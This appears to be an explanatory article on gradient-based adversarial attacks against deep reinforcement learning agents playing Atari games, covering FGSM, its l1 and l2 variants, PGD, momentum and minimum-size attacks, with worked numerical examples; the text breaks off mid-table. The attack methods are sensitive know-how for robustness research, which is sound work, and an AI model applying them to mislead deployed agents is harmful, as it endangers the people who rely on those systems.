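# Gradient-based attacks that perturb every pixel of every frame seen by a deep reinforcement learning agent

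## Atari agents, their input frames and the point of attack

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions in an environment. The network receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its choices earn more reward. Since 2013, researchers have used games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, as a standard test bed for such systems, because the same program can learn dozens of different games from the screen image.

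These networks share a weakness with image classifiers. An attacker can make the network choose a different action by adding a small, computed pattern to the picture, and a human observer would not notice the change. In the original 2017 attack, the attacker computes the pattern from the agent's own network and spreads it over nearly every pixel of every frame.

### Pong as a learning problem

In Pong, the agent and the game program each steer a paddle to knock a ball back and forth, and whichever side lets the ball through loses the point. The reward is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 at all other times. One game, played to 21 points, is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so in Pong it lies between −21 and 21. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reported returns of −20.4 for random moves,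 −3 for an expert human player after about two hours of play, and 20 for its trained agent.

The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it sees to either a single action or a probability for each action. The Atari emulator offers six actions in Pong, but Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, checked each one by hand and found that every action either moves the paddle up, moves it down or does nothing. An attacker can therefore change the agent's action without changing how the paddle moves.

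A *Q-value* is an estimate of an action's long-run value. For a situation s and an action a, Q(s, a) is the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are the rewards that follow if the agent takes action a now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The discount factor γ is a little below 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward that comes a hundred decisions later counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Suppose the ball is dropping towards the bottom corner and the paddle is in the middle. "Down" then has a clearly higher Q-value than "up", because moving up would lose the point. When the ball is still at the far end, the two values are close because the agent has time to correct a wrong move.

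Atari agents learn to maximise something slightly different from the game score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a review of how researchers use the standard Atari test platform, note that agents train on discounted rewards while evaluators count the undiscounted score. Many agents also train on only the sign of each reward, so a kill worth 200 points and one worth 10 both count as +1. This loses no information in Pong, but in Seaquest or Space Invaders it puts the Q-values on a different scale from the game score, which is what studies of attacks report.

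Five training algorithms recur in this literature, and their networks produce different kinds of output. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) and its synchronous version, A2C, train an "actor", which gives a probability for each action, and a "critic", which estimates the reward still to come. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also produce action probabilities. TRPO limits how far each training update may move these probabilities, and PPO keeps its updates small by simpler means. The term *action scores* covers both Q-values and probabilities.

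### From the screen to the network

The console produces 60 colour images a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image contains 100,800 numbers. Mnih and colleagues found this too much data to feed to a network directly, so they shrank the images first. Their procedure is still in use with small changes, for example in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026).

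1. The agent decides only once every four images, and the emulator repeats the chosen action in between. Running the emulator costs far less than running the network, so training gets through roughly four times as many games in the same time.
2. The program merges the last two of the four images by keeping the brighter value at each pixel. The Atari hardware drew some objects only in every other image and relied on the slow fade of old television screens to hide the gaps. Mnih and colleagues ran into this in Space Invaders, where the lasers vanished from the agent's view until they shortened the repeat from four images to three.
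3. Colour becomes grey by the formula Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.
4. The grey image shrinks to 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers. (The 2013 version shrank it to 110 by 84 and then cropped it, because the graphics-card code of the time expected squares.)
5. The program divides the pixel values, whole numbers from 0 to 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. One step of grey is now 1/255, or about 0.0039.
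6. The four most recent processed frames go into the network together as one block of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, the *stacked input*.

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that stacking several consecutive frames lets the network infer direction and approximate speed without any memory of its own. According to *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the four stacked frames span 16 screen images, which is a little over a quarter of a second of play. The agent makes about 15 decisions per second, and each processed frame stays in the stack for four of them.

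Some attack studies depart from the standard preprocessing. Kos and Song cropped and scaled the Pong screen to a single grey frame of 42 by 42, or 1,764 pixels. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, kept the standard 84 by 84 stack but left the pixels on the 0–255 scale, where a change of 1 equals a change of 0.0039 on the 0–1 scale. Comparing perturbation sizes across papers therefore requires converting them to a common scale.

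The network is small by present standards. In the 2013 version, the first layer slides 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels across the stacked input, and the second slides 32 filters of 4 by 4 across the result. A layer of 256 units combines the second layer's outputs, and an output layer has one unit for each available action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Every step has a known derivative, so the training algorithm can compute how the error would change with each weight and adjust the weights to reduce it. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes how a chosen objective would change with the input. This *gradient* with respect to the input contains one number for each of the 28,224 input values, giving the direction and rate at which the objective changes as that value rises.

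### Three places to intervene

An attacker who wants to change what the agent sees could do it at three points along this path.

| Where | What the attacker alters | Size | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw screen | The colour image from the console | 210 × 160 × 3 | 100,800 |
| Processed frame | One grey image after shrinking | 84 × 84 | 7,056 |
| Stacked input | The block that enters the network | 84 × 84 × 4 | 28,224 |

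The published gradient attacks perturb the network's own input, which in the standard set-up is the stacked input. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes perturbing the "raw input of the policy", which can mislead because that input is the last four images after they have been converted to grey, shrunk and scaled. In Kos and Song's set-up, the network takes one frame at a time, so its input is a single processed frame.

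Adding a pattern to the stacked input gives the attacker more freedom than adding it to the raw screen. A pattern on the raw screen would have to consist of whole steps of colour and survive the merging of two images, a grey conversion that gives blue a weight of only 11 per cent, and a reduction from 33,600 pixels to 7,056. A pattern added to the stacked input skips this processing, and its values can be fractions of a grey step. Huang and colleagues used perturbations as small as 0.001 per pixel, about a quarter of one step, which disappear if someone saves the picture as an ordinary 8-bit image. Each frame also sits in four successive stacks, so the attacker can perturb it differently each time, whereas someone who tampers with frames as they arrive can perturb each one only once. However, attacking the stacked input requires access to the agent's software, between the preprocessing and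 the network.

The attacker does not change the game itself at any of the three points, so the ball, both paddles and the score stay as the emulator has them. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) separate attacks on observations from attacks on an environment's dynamics because the two affect an episode differently. A false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that moment, whereas a changed transition affects everything that follows, whatever the agent does.

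### Terms for the attack

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gives a different output. Schott and colleagues state the usual formulation as a constrained maximisation, in which the attacker looks for the altered input x′ that changes the network's output most while keeping its distance from the original x to at most ε. The limit ε, *epsilon*, is the attacker's budget, and the way of measuring distance is the *norm*.

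Under the maximum norm, written l-infinity, no single pixel may change by more than epsilon. Because the limit applies to each pixel separately, an attacker has reason to change every pixel by the full amount, which produces a dense perturbation. The l1 norm instead limits the sum of all the changes. Huang and colleagues matched the two by setting the l1 limit to epsilon times the number of inputs. At an epsilon of 0.001, the l1 limit is about 28, which allows an attacker to shift all 28,224 values by 0.001 or turn 28 of them from black to white. They also matched the l2 norm, which measures ordinary straight-line distance, by setting its limit to 168 times epsilon.

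A *white-box* attacker has the victim's architecture and weights and can therefore compute the gradient exactly. A *black-box* attacker lacks them, but may compute gradients on a *surrogate*, a separate network trained for the same task. A *test-time* attack is made on a trained agent whose weights no longer change. An *untargeted* attack aims to change the agent's action to any other, while a *targeted* attack aims to produce a particular one.

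Qu and colleagues introduced two further labels for habits of earlier work that they wanted to depart from. A *full-state adversary* may perturb almost all the pixels of an input. A *fully-chanced attack* strikes at every time step, which under the standard pipeline means at every decision, or once per four screen images. Qu and colleagues summarise the combination of these two with white-box access as "perturbing every pixel of every frame" and consider it too intensive to be of much practical relevance. The two labels are independent, since an attacker could perturb every pixel in a few well-chosen frames or a few pixels in every frame.

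### Where the attack came from

The idea began with image classifiers. In 2013 Szegedy and co-workers reported that deep networks misclassify pictures that differ only slightly from ones they classify correctly, and that networks with different architectures and training data often fail on the same altered picture. Random noise is less effective at causing errors, even when it is much stronger. In 2014 Goodfellow and co-workers published the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which reduced the computation needed to one gradient per picture.

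Researchers next attacked reinforcement learning agents, in the first half of 2017. Behzadan and Munir (2017) published the first of these attacks in January, in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, using a DQN learning to play a home-made version of Pong. They mainly targeted the learning process. The attacker alters frames during training, with perturbations computed on a replica of the agent's network, so that the agent gradually adopts a policy of the attacker's choosing. Before trying this, they tested whether adversarial examples worked on snapshots of the network.

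In February, Huang and colleagues trained DQN, TRPO and A3C agents on four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders), then perturbed their input at test time, both with and without access to the agents' weights. Kos and Song, who had worked independently, followed in May with a paper submitted to the same workshop. They tested only A3C on Pong, and examined how the attack compares with random noise, whether the attacker can skip frames, and whether retraining helps the agent resist it.

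Which study came first depends on the kind of attack. Huang and colleagues claim priority for attacks at test time and describe Behzadan and Munir's work as interference with training. Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with showing that DQNs are susceptible to adversarial examples, and treat the result of Huang and colleagues as later support. The two accounts are compatible, given the tests on snapshots. The every-pixel, every-frame attack on a finished agent began with the studies by Huang and colleagues and by Kos and Song. Both used FGSM, which Goodfellow, one of Huang's co-authors, had helped introduce.

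## The one-step attack: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived FGSM for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started from a linear function, for which the most damaging perturbation has an exact formula, and then treated a neural network as if it were linear over short distances.

### The best perturbation of a linear function

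Take a function that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker who adds ηᵢ to each input changes the output by w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. Under the maximum-norm limit, each ηᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others are, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. A term is largest when ηᵢ equals ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The best perturbation is therefore

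η = ε · sign(w),

and it raises the output by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. If the average size of a weight is m, the rise is εmn. (Goodfellow and colleagues print the perturbation as sign(w) at this point, but their εmn includes the missing ε.)

The rise is proportional to n, although no single input moves by more than ε. With enough inputs, even changes smaller than one step of grey, which ordinary digital images discard, can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues' derivation requires neither overfitting nor the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, which were the usual explanations of adversarial examples at the time. They illustrated it with logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The sign formula is exact for such a model, and at an ε of 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. That ε is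 large, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them.

### A worked example with 28,224 inputs

Suppose that the gap between an Atari agent's best and second-best action scores were a linear function of its stacked input, with 28,224 weights that are all 0.05 in size, some positive and some negative. The attacker wants to shrink the gap. At an epsilon of 0.001, the sign attack moves it by

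28,224 × 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 1.41.

If the best action led by 1, the agent now prefers the other one.

If the attacker instead chooses at random whether to add or subtract 0.001 at each input, most of the terms cancel. The average shift is zero, and the standard deviation is 0.05 × 0.001 × √28,224 ≈ 0.0084. The sign attack is stronger by a factor of 168, the square root of the number of inputs. For random signs to produce a typical shift of 1.41, each pixel would have to change by 0.168, or about 43 grey levels, whereas the sign attack changes each pixel by a quarter of a level.

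By the same reasoning, the ratio for Kos and Song's smaller input of 1,764 pixels would be 42. Their comparison of FGSM with noise does not test this figure cleanly, because they drew each pixel's noise between zero and a positive limit. This noise brightened the whole picture as well as speckling it, so the average shift need not be zero.

### Linearising the network's loss

A neural network is not linear, but at any given input it has a gradient, which describes the linear function that fits it best nearby. FGSM applies the sign formula to that function. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how badly the output of a network with weights θ on input x matches a label y. For a small perturbation,

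J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓJ · η,

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the input. It takes the place of w, and the perturbation becomes

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Whether this works depends on how far the approximation holds. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to hold well because designers favour nearly linear components, which make networks easy to train. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The Atari networks of Huang and colleagues have ReLUs after every hidden layer. Such a network is exactly linear until a change in the input switches a unit on or off.

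For an agent with action probabilities, the attack on one stacked input runs as follows.

1. The attacker feeds the input x through the network. The last layer gives a raw score zᵢ for each action, and the *softmax* turns these scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).
2. The attacker takes the most probable action as the label y.
3. The loss is the cross-entropy, J = −log p_y. It is zero when the agent is certain of action y and grows as the probability of y falls.
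4. A backward pass through the network gives ∇ₓJ.
5. The attacker keeps only the sign of each of its 28,224 numbers: +1, −1 or 0.
6. The attacker multiplies the signs by epsilon and adds them to x.
7. The attacker clips the result, so that any value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1.

The network receives the altered input in place of x, and at the next decision the attacker begins again.

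Step 2 uses the agent's own top-ranked action as the label because game frames, unlike an image classifier's test pictures, don't come with correct answers. Huang and colleagues assume that the action a well-trained agent ranks highest is the best one. Kos and Song make the same assumption, as do Tekgul and Marchal (2021) in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a later study of Atari agents. If the agent was about to make a bad move, the attack may push it towards a better one, so the method works best against strong agents.

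Huang and colleagues' description omits step 7, clipping. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats clipping as part of FGSM in practice, and *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that act from images, clips to the 0–255 range in one of its comparison attacks. Without clipping, the network may receive a brightness of −0.001, which no screen can produce. Clipping also prevents black pixels from getting darker, so it removes every downward step on a black background.

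The gradient in step 4 has a useful form. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it in terms of the gradients of the raw scores, and their expression rearranges to

∇ₓJ = Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y), summed over every action i other than y.

The attacker thus raises each rival action relative to the favourite, in proportion to the rival's current probability. With two actions, the sum has one term and FGSM reduces to the worked example. With six, the most likely rival usually has the most influence. In Pong, several of the six actions move the paddle the same way, so that rival may be a duplicate of the favourite. Part of the perturbation then goes into a change that has no effect on the game.

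### The extra step for a DQN agent

A DQN agent always takes the action with the largest Q-value, so its policy gives that action a probability of 1 and the rest 0. A tiny change to the input almost never alters which Q-value is largest, so these probabilities stay the same. The loss, −log 1, is therefore zero throughout the neighbourhood, and so is its gradient. The loss jumps only at the boundary where two actions tie, and it has no gradient there. Training doesn't have this problem because it uses the Q-values directly, before the agent picks the largest.

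Huang and colleagues therefore put the Q-values through a softmax when they compute the perturbation:

pᵢ = exp(Qᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ / T), with the *temperature* T set to 1.

The largest Q-value still gets the largest probability, so the label is the same, but the probabilities now vary smoothly with the input. Only the attacker uses the softmax, and the agent still chooses the action with the largest Q-value. *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* (2025) applies a softmax for the same reason to a DQN agent that adjusts radiotherapy plans.

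The softmax has another advantage over simply lowering the Q-value of the chosen action, because the loss then depends only on the differences between Q-values, which determine the agent's action. A perturbation that lowered all the Q-values by the same amount would change neither the softmax probabilities nor the agent's choice.

The softmax depends on the size of the gaps between Q-values. Suppose one action has a Q-value of 1.0 and the other five have 0.9. The agent always takes the first action, but the softmax gives it a probability of only 18 per cent and each of the others 16 per cent. The FGSM gradient then weights the other five actions almost equally. If the gaps were a hundred times larger, the first action would have a probability of about 99.98 per cent. Many Atari agents train on the sign of each reward, so their Q-values tend to be closer to the first case. Lowering the softmax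 temperature would concentrate the attack on the action with the second-highest Q-value, and raising it would spread the attack more evenly.

### When the gradient is zero

A probability close to 1 makes the gradient small, because every pᵢ in the sum above is then close to 0. FGSM still works with a small gradient, since 10⁻²⁰ has the same sign as 10. It fails when the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero and the attacker adds nothing to the frame. Anyone who looks only at the game score would then conclude that the agent had withstood the attack.

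Neural networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. Once the favourite's raw score leads by about 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1. In Croce and Hein's original form of the gradient, the term that lowers the favourite's score then becomes zero, and only the terms that raise the rivals' scores remain. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, give the smallest positive 32-bit number as about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. A rival more than about 103 points behind has a smaller probability than that, which rounds to 0. If every rival is that far behind, the whole gradient is zero.

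Mahmood and colleagues met this problem in networks trained, without any defence against attack, to recognise filled-in bubbles on ballot papers. On one network, all 1,000 bubble images they tried gave a gradient of exactly zero at the first step, while a simple linear classifier gave no zero gradients on the same images. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, had already reported the problem in ordinary image classifiers, though Mahmood and colleagues believed that all earlier cases had come from deliberate defences. In Lee and Chandrakasan's tests, many of the images on which FGSM failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸.

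One simple remedy is to divide the raw scores by a constant before the softmax, which is the same as raising the temperature. Croce and Hein did this for a published classifier whose gradient had vanished at almost every pixel, and a previously useless attack began to work. Another is to compute the loss for the second most likely class and step in the direction that reduces it. Lee and Chandrakasan found this to be the better of the two. When they applied it to the pictures that had survived plain FGSM on one network, the remaining accuracy fell from 28.7 to 9.9 per cent.

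These results all come from image classifiers. A DQN agent with rewards between −1 and 1 is less exposed to saturation, since a single move in Pong rarely decides more than about one point and a gap of 17 between Q-values is very unlikely. Agents that output probabilities have no such limit on their raw scores. Huang and colleagues trained their A3C agents with an entropy term, a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, which works against saturation. One line of code can check for saturation by counting the zeros in the gradient, and an attack that appears to fail is hard to interpret without that count.

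Individual pixels can also have a gradient of exactly zero even when the rest of the gradient is nonzero. A ReLU that is switched off passes no gradient back, so a pixel's gradient is zero if every path from it to the action scores runs through units that are off. In the network that Huang and colleagues used, the first layer's 8-by-8 filters move four pixels at a time. A pixel in the middle of the frame feeds 64 first-layer units, compared with 16 for a pixel in the corner. In a large area of uniform brightness, all the units that share a filter receive identical input and switch off together. Such areas are common in Atari games, and they are where the attack is most likely to leave pixels unchanged.

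"Every pixel" therefore means nearly every pixel. The sign operation makes the perturbation this dense because it moves a pixel with a tiny gradient by the same epsilon as the most influential pixel on the screen. When image classifiers are trained on FGSM examples, their resistance to stronger attacks can suddenly collapse. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) attribute this collapse partly to these tiny gradients and propose setting them to zero before taking the sign.

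### Three ways to measure the same budget

Huang and colleagues also derived the best perturbation under the l2 and l1 norms, again treating the loss as linear. With d for the number of inputs, here 28,224, the three versions are:

| Limit | Perturbation η | Rise in a linear function with weights w |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm: ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε | ε · sign(∇ₓJ) | ε × the sum of the weights' sizes |
| l2: ‖η‖₂ ≤ ε√d | ε√d · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂ | ε√d × the straight-line length of w |
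| l1: ‖η‖₁ ≤ εd | Move the inputs with the largest gradients to 0 or 1, in order, until the changes add up to εd | Up to εd × the size of the largest weight |

The l2 version keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's components instead of reducing them to signs. It is still dense, since every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes, but a pixel with ten times the gradient of its neighbour changes ten times as much. In classifier research it is called the "Fast Gradient L2" method (*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, 2018). Both dense versions remain standard tools. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for testing agents, applies the maximum norm to agents that choose from a list of actions and the l2 norm to agents that output continuous quantities such as motor forces.

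The l1 version is sparse. The attacker ranks the inputs by the size of their gradient and changes each in turn to full white or full black until the budget runs out. At an epsilon of 0.001, the budget is enough to move about 28 pixels between black and white, or about 56 mid-grey pixels to either extreme. Huang and colleagues write this ranking using the gradient with respect to the network's weights, θ, but they must have meant the gradient with respect to the input, since only that gives one value per pixel.

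If all the weights are 0.05 in size, as in the worked example, the three versions are equally strong. Moving 28 pixels by 1 shifts the gap by about 1.41, as does moving 28,224 pixels by 0.001, and the l2 formula gives the same perturbation as the sign formula. The versions differ in strength when some pixels matter more than others. Suppose half the weights are 0.09 and half are 0.01, so that the average is still 0.05. The maximum-norm attack still moves the gap by 1.41, but the l2 attack moves it by 1.81, and the l1 attack, which leaves the weak pixels unchanged, moves it by 2.54. For a linear function, the l1 attack is never weaker than the l2 attack, and the l2 attack is never weaker than the maximum-norm attack. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' observation that, at equal epsilon, the l1 version hurt their agents most.

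Two examples show a DQN agent playing Pong, one under a maximum-norm perturbation and the other under an l1 perturbation. In both, the agent chose a good action on the original input, but after the perturbation it missed the ball and lost the point. The maximum-norm perturbation was invisible, while the l1 perturbation drew a second ball, lower on the screen than the real one. The attack only looks for the pixels that most affect the choice of action, and in Pong those are plausibly the pixels where a ball might be. The limit of 28 pixels across four stacked frames allows seven per frame, enough to draw an object as small as the ball. A person watching the altered frames could see the false ball, so the l1 version suits an attacker who does not need to stay hidden.

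### Where a real network departs from the linear picture

The weight of 0.05 in the worked example is an assumption. In a real network, the gradient varies between pixels and frames, and the gap the attacker has to close varies too. The example shows why many small changes can outweigh noise, but we cannot use it to predict the epsilon at which a particular agent will fail.

The linear approximation also becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows, because units switch on and off. In a small image classifier, Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM perturbation of 8/255, or about 0.031, switched 7.7 per cent of the ReLUs, and smaller perturbations switched fewer. The 0.001 used in the Atari attacks is about thirty times smaller, so the approximation is probably good for the maximum-norm version. The l1 version applies it to much larger changes in individual pixels. The gradient describes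 the effect of brightening a pixel slightly, but the attacker uses it to decide which pixels to turn from black to white. The result in Pong is evidence that the ranking of pixels can still be useful for changes this large, but the formula no longer guarantees that the chosen pixels are the best ones.

Evidence is mixed on how the outputs change along the attack direction. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image along its FGSM direction and plotted a digit classifier's score for each class. The scores followed straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong answers held over wide ranges of epsilon. Kos and Song mapped one frame of Pong, with the FGSM direction on one axis and a random perpendicular direction on the other, and coloured each point by the agent's action. Their map is split into small patches of different actions, even after they merge the actions that move the paddle identically.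 Some of this may come from their method. An A3C agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, and Kos and Song coloured each point by the most common of only seven samples. Where two actions are almost equally likely, seven samples will produce patches even if the underlying probabilities change smoothly. A map of the probabilities themselves would show whether they do.

For some networks, the loss curves so sharply near the clean input that the gradient there points in a poor direction for the attack. Training on FGSM examples alone can cause this. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) includes one such image classifier, which kept 73 per cent accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. PGD, which recomputes the gradient after each of many small steps, reduced its accuracy to 0 per cent within the same limit.

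## Multi-step attacks and the choice of loss

In Huang and colleagues' version of FGSM, the attacker computes the gradient once, at the clean input, and tries to make the agent's preferred action less probable. Later attacks repeat the gradient computation, change the aim, or do both. The attacker expresses the aim as a *loss*, a number that the perturbation is meant to increase or decrease.

### Repeating the gradient step

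When ReLUs switch on or off during a perturbation, the gradient from the clean input may move a pixel the wrong way. Two pixels are enough to show the effect. Let u and v be the changes to them in units of epsilon, so that each lies between −1 and 1, and suppose that the loss to be raised is

J = 2u − v + 4 · max(0, u + 0.5v − 0.2).

The last term is a ReLU, which is off at the clean input, where u and v are both 0. The gradient there is (2, −1), so FGSM jumps to (1, −1) and reaches a loss of 4.2. An attacker who takes steps half as long first moves to (0.5, −0.5). The ReLU is on there and the gradient is (6, 1), so increasing v now increases the loss. Three more half-steps lead through (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) to (1, 1), where the loss is 6.2.

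Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies this idea to all 28,224 inputs.

1. **Start.** The attacker sets x⁰ to the clean input x, or to a random point within epsilon of it.
2. **Step.** The attacker computes the gradient at the current point xᵏ and moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. **Projection.** If a pixel is now more than epsilon from its clean value, the attacker moves it back to the limit. The attacker also clips all values to between 0 and 1.
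4. **Stop.** After K rounds of steps 2 and 3, the agent receives xᴷ.

With a clean start, a single round and α equal to epsilon, PGD is the same as FGSM.

The RoAd-RL library of Mohan and colleagues takes ten steps of 0.1 epsilon by default, with an optional random start. Without the random start, these steps add up to exactly epsilon, so no pixel can cross the limit and the projection has no effect. A pixel that moves the wrong way once can then end no further than 0.8 epsilon from its clean value. In the two-pixel example, two half-steps stop at (1, 0) with a loss of 5.2. Longer steps or more of them let the attacker correct early mistakes, but the projection is then needed to keep pixels within the limit.

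In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked DQN agents using ten-step PGD with an epsilon of 1/255, which lets each pixel change by at most one grey level. Over 50 episodes per game, the average return of ordinarily trained agents fell from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in Bank Heist. They compared agents rather than attacks, so the results do not show how much the nine extra steps contributed. A weaker attack might also have reached −21, the minimum in Pong.

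Repeating the gradient step probably helps little at an epsilon of 0.001 or less, where the network is close to linear, and more at larger epsilons. An attacker can test whether K, the number of steps, is high enough by raising it until the agent's return stops falling. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on their most resistant agents and found no material difference between 10 steps and 50.

### Momentum

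PGD forgets each gradient as soon as it has taken the step. Momentum methods keep a running total,

gᵏ⁺¹ = μgᵏ + ∇ₓJ(xᵏ) / ‖∇ₓJ(xᵏ)‖₁,

and step in the direction of sign(gᵏ⁺¹). The factor μ controls how much of the old total survives. If a pixel's gradient keeps the same sign, its total builds up, and if the sign alternates, the contributions largely cancel. Nesterov momentum changes where the attacker computes the gradient: at the point to which the accumulated total would carry the input, instead of at the current point.

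Korkmaz brought Nesterov momentum to attacks on agents in 2020, still aiming to make the agent's preferred action less probable. The attack carries momentum over from one time step of the game to the next. Successive stacked inputs share three of their four frames, so the old direction is a reasonable first guess, though an imperfect one because each frame moves back one place in the stack. The old direction still lines up with the static background but not with moving objects such as the ball.

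Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, tested the same attack objective with and without momentum on 13 Atari agents. Momentum lowered the average return further for 12 agents and left it the same for one. The benefit ranged from negligible (53 to 52 in Boxing) to a halving of the agent's remaining score (356 to 179 for an A2C agent playing Seaquest).

### Attacks that seek the smallest change

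PGD uses a fixed budget and looks for the largest effect. Schott and colleagues contrast this with the reverse problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's output at all:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, both developed for image classifiers, solve versions of this problem.

DeepFool treats the action scores as linear near the current input. For each action i other than the agent's preferred action y, the attacker divides the gap between their scores, z_y − zᵢ, by the length of that gap's gradient. The result estimates the straight-line distance to the point where the two actions tie. The attacker moves to the nearest such point, recomputes the gradients because the real boundary is curved, and repeats until the preferred action changes.

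The linear agent from the example in the previous section had a gap of 1 and 28,224 weights of size 0.05. Its boundary is 1 / (0.05 × 168) ≈ 0.12 away in the l2 norm. Under the maximum norm, the smallest epsilon that reaches it is 1 / (0.05 × 28,224) ≈ 0.0007, so a fixed budget of 0.001 would overshoot the boundary by about 40 per cent.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the constraint into a penalty. In its untargeted l2 form, the attacker minimises

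‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ, −κ).

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second falls as the score of the best alternative action approaches that of the agent's original choice, and it stops falling once the alternative's score is higher by κ. The attacker repeats the minimisation for several values of c to find the one that changes the action with the smallest perturbation. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019) replaced FGSM with this method in Huang and colleagues' attack. They judged it too slow to run in real time, but FGSM fast enough. Their white-box tests across five environments used FGSM and a trained perturbation network.

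A minimum-size attack is better suited to measuring how close each frame is to a change of action than to lowering the return. The perturbation stops just past the point where two actions tie. This is enough to change a DQN agent's action, but an A3C agent samples its actions, so it will still choose the action it originally favoured about as often as the new one. A positive κ pushes the input further across the boundary. In Pong, crossing the nearest boundary may also only switch the agent to another action with the same effect.

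### The losses

The same PGD procedure can optimise many losses. In the formulas below, x is the clean input, x′ is the perturbed input, and p_a is the probability of action a. On the clean input, y is the top-ranked action and w is the action with the lowest Q-value.

| Aim | What the attacker optimises |
|---|---|
| Lower the favourite action | Maximise −log p_y(x′) |
| Raise the best rival above the favourite | Maximise max_a≠y Q(x′, a) − Q(x′, y) |
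| Raise the worst action | Maximise log p_w(x′) |
| Maximise the divergence from the clean probabilities | Maximise Σ p_a(x) · log[p_a(x) / p_a(x′)] |
| Maximise another distance between the two distributions | Maximise −log Σ √(p_a(x) · p_a(x′)) |
| Lower the value of the agent's behaviour | Minimise Σ p_a(x′) · Q(x, a) |

The loss in the second row measures the lead of one action's score over another's rather than a probability, so it avoids the softmax and the vanishing gradients that come with it. Zhang and colleagues used this lead to train DQN agents to resist attack. The penalty in the Carlini-Wagner formula is the same quantity with its sign reversed and a cap applied.

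In 2018, Pattanaik and co-authors proposed aiming for the worst action. They reasoned that a different action may be almost as good as the original, while the action with the lowest Q-value should reduce the agent's reward the most. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, in the fourth row, is the loss in Zhang and colleagues' *maximal action difference* (MAD) attack. In 2025, Duan and co-authors replaced it with the Bhattacharyya distance, in the fifth row, to attack agents that navigate robots.

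These aims can favour different outcomes. Suppose an agent gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and their true Q-values are 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, so B is nearly as good as A and C is much worse. Suppose also that the budget allows the attacker to produce any one of three altered outputs.

| Output | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | Divergence from clean | Expected Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
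| Clean | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Mostly B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Mostly C | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| Mostly A | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

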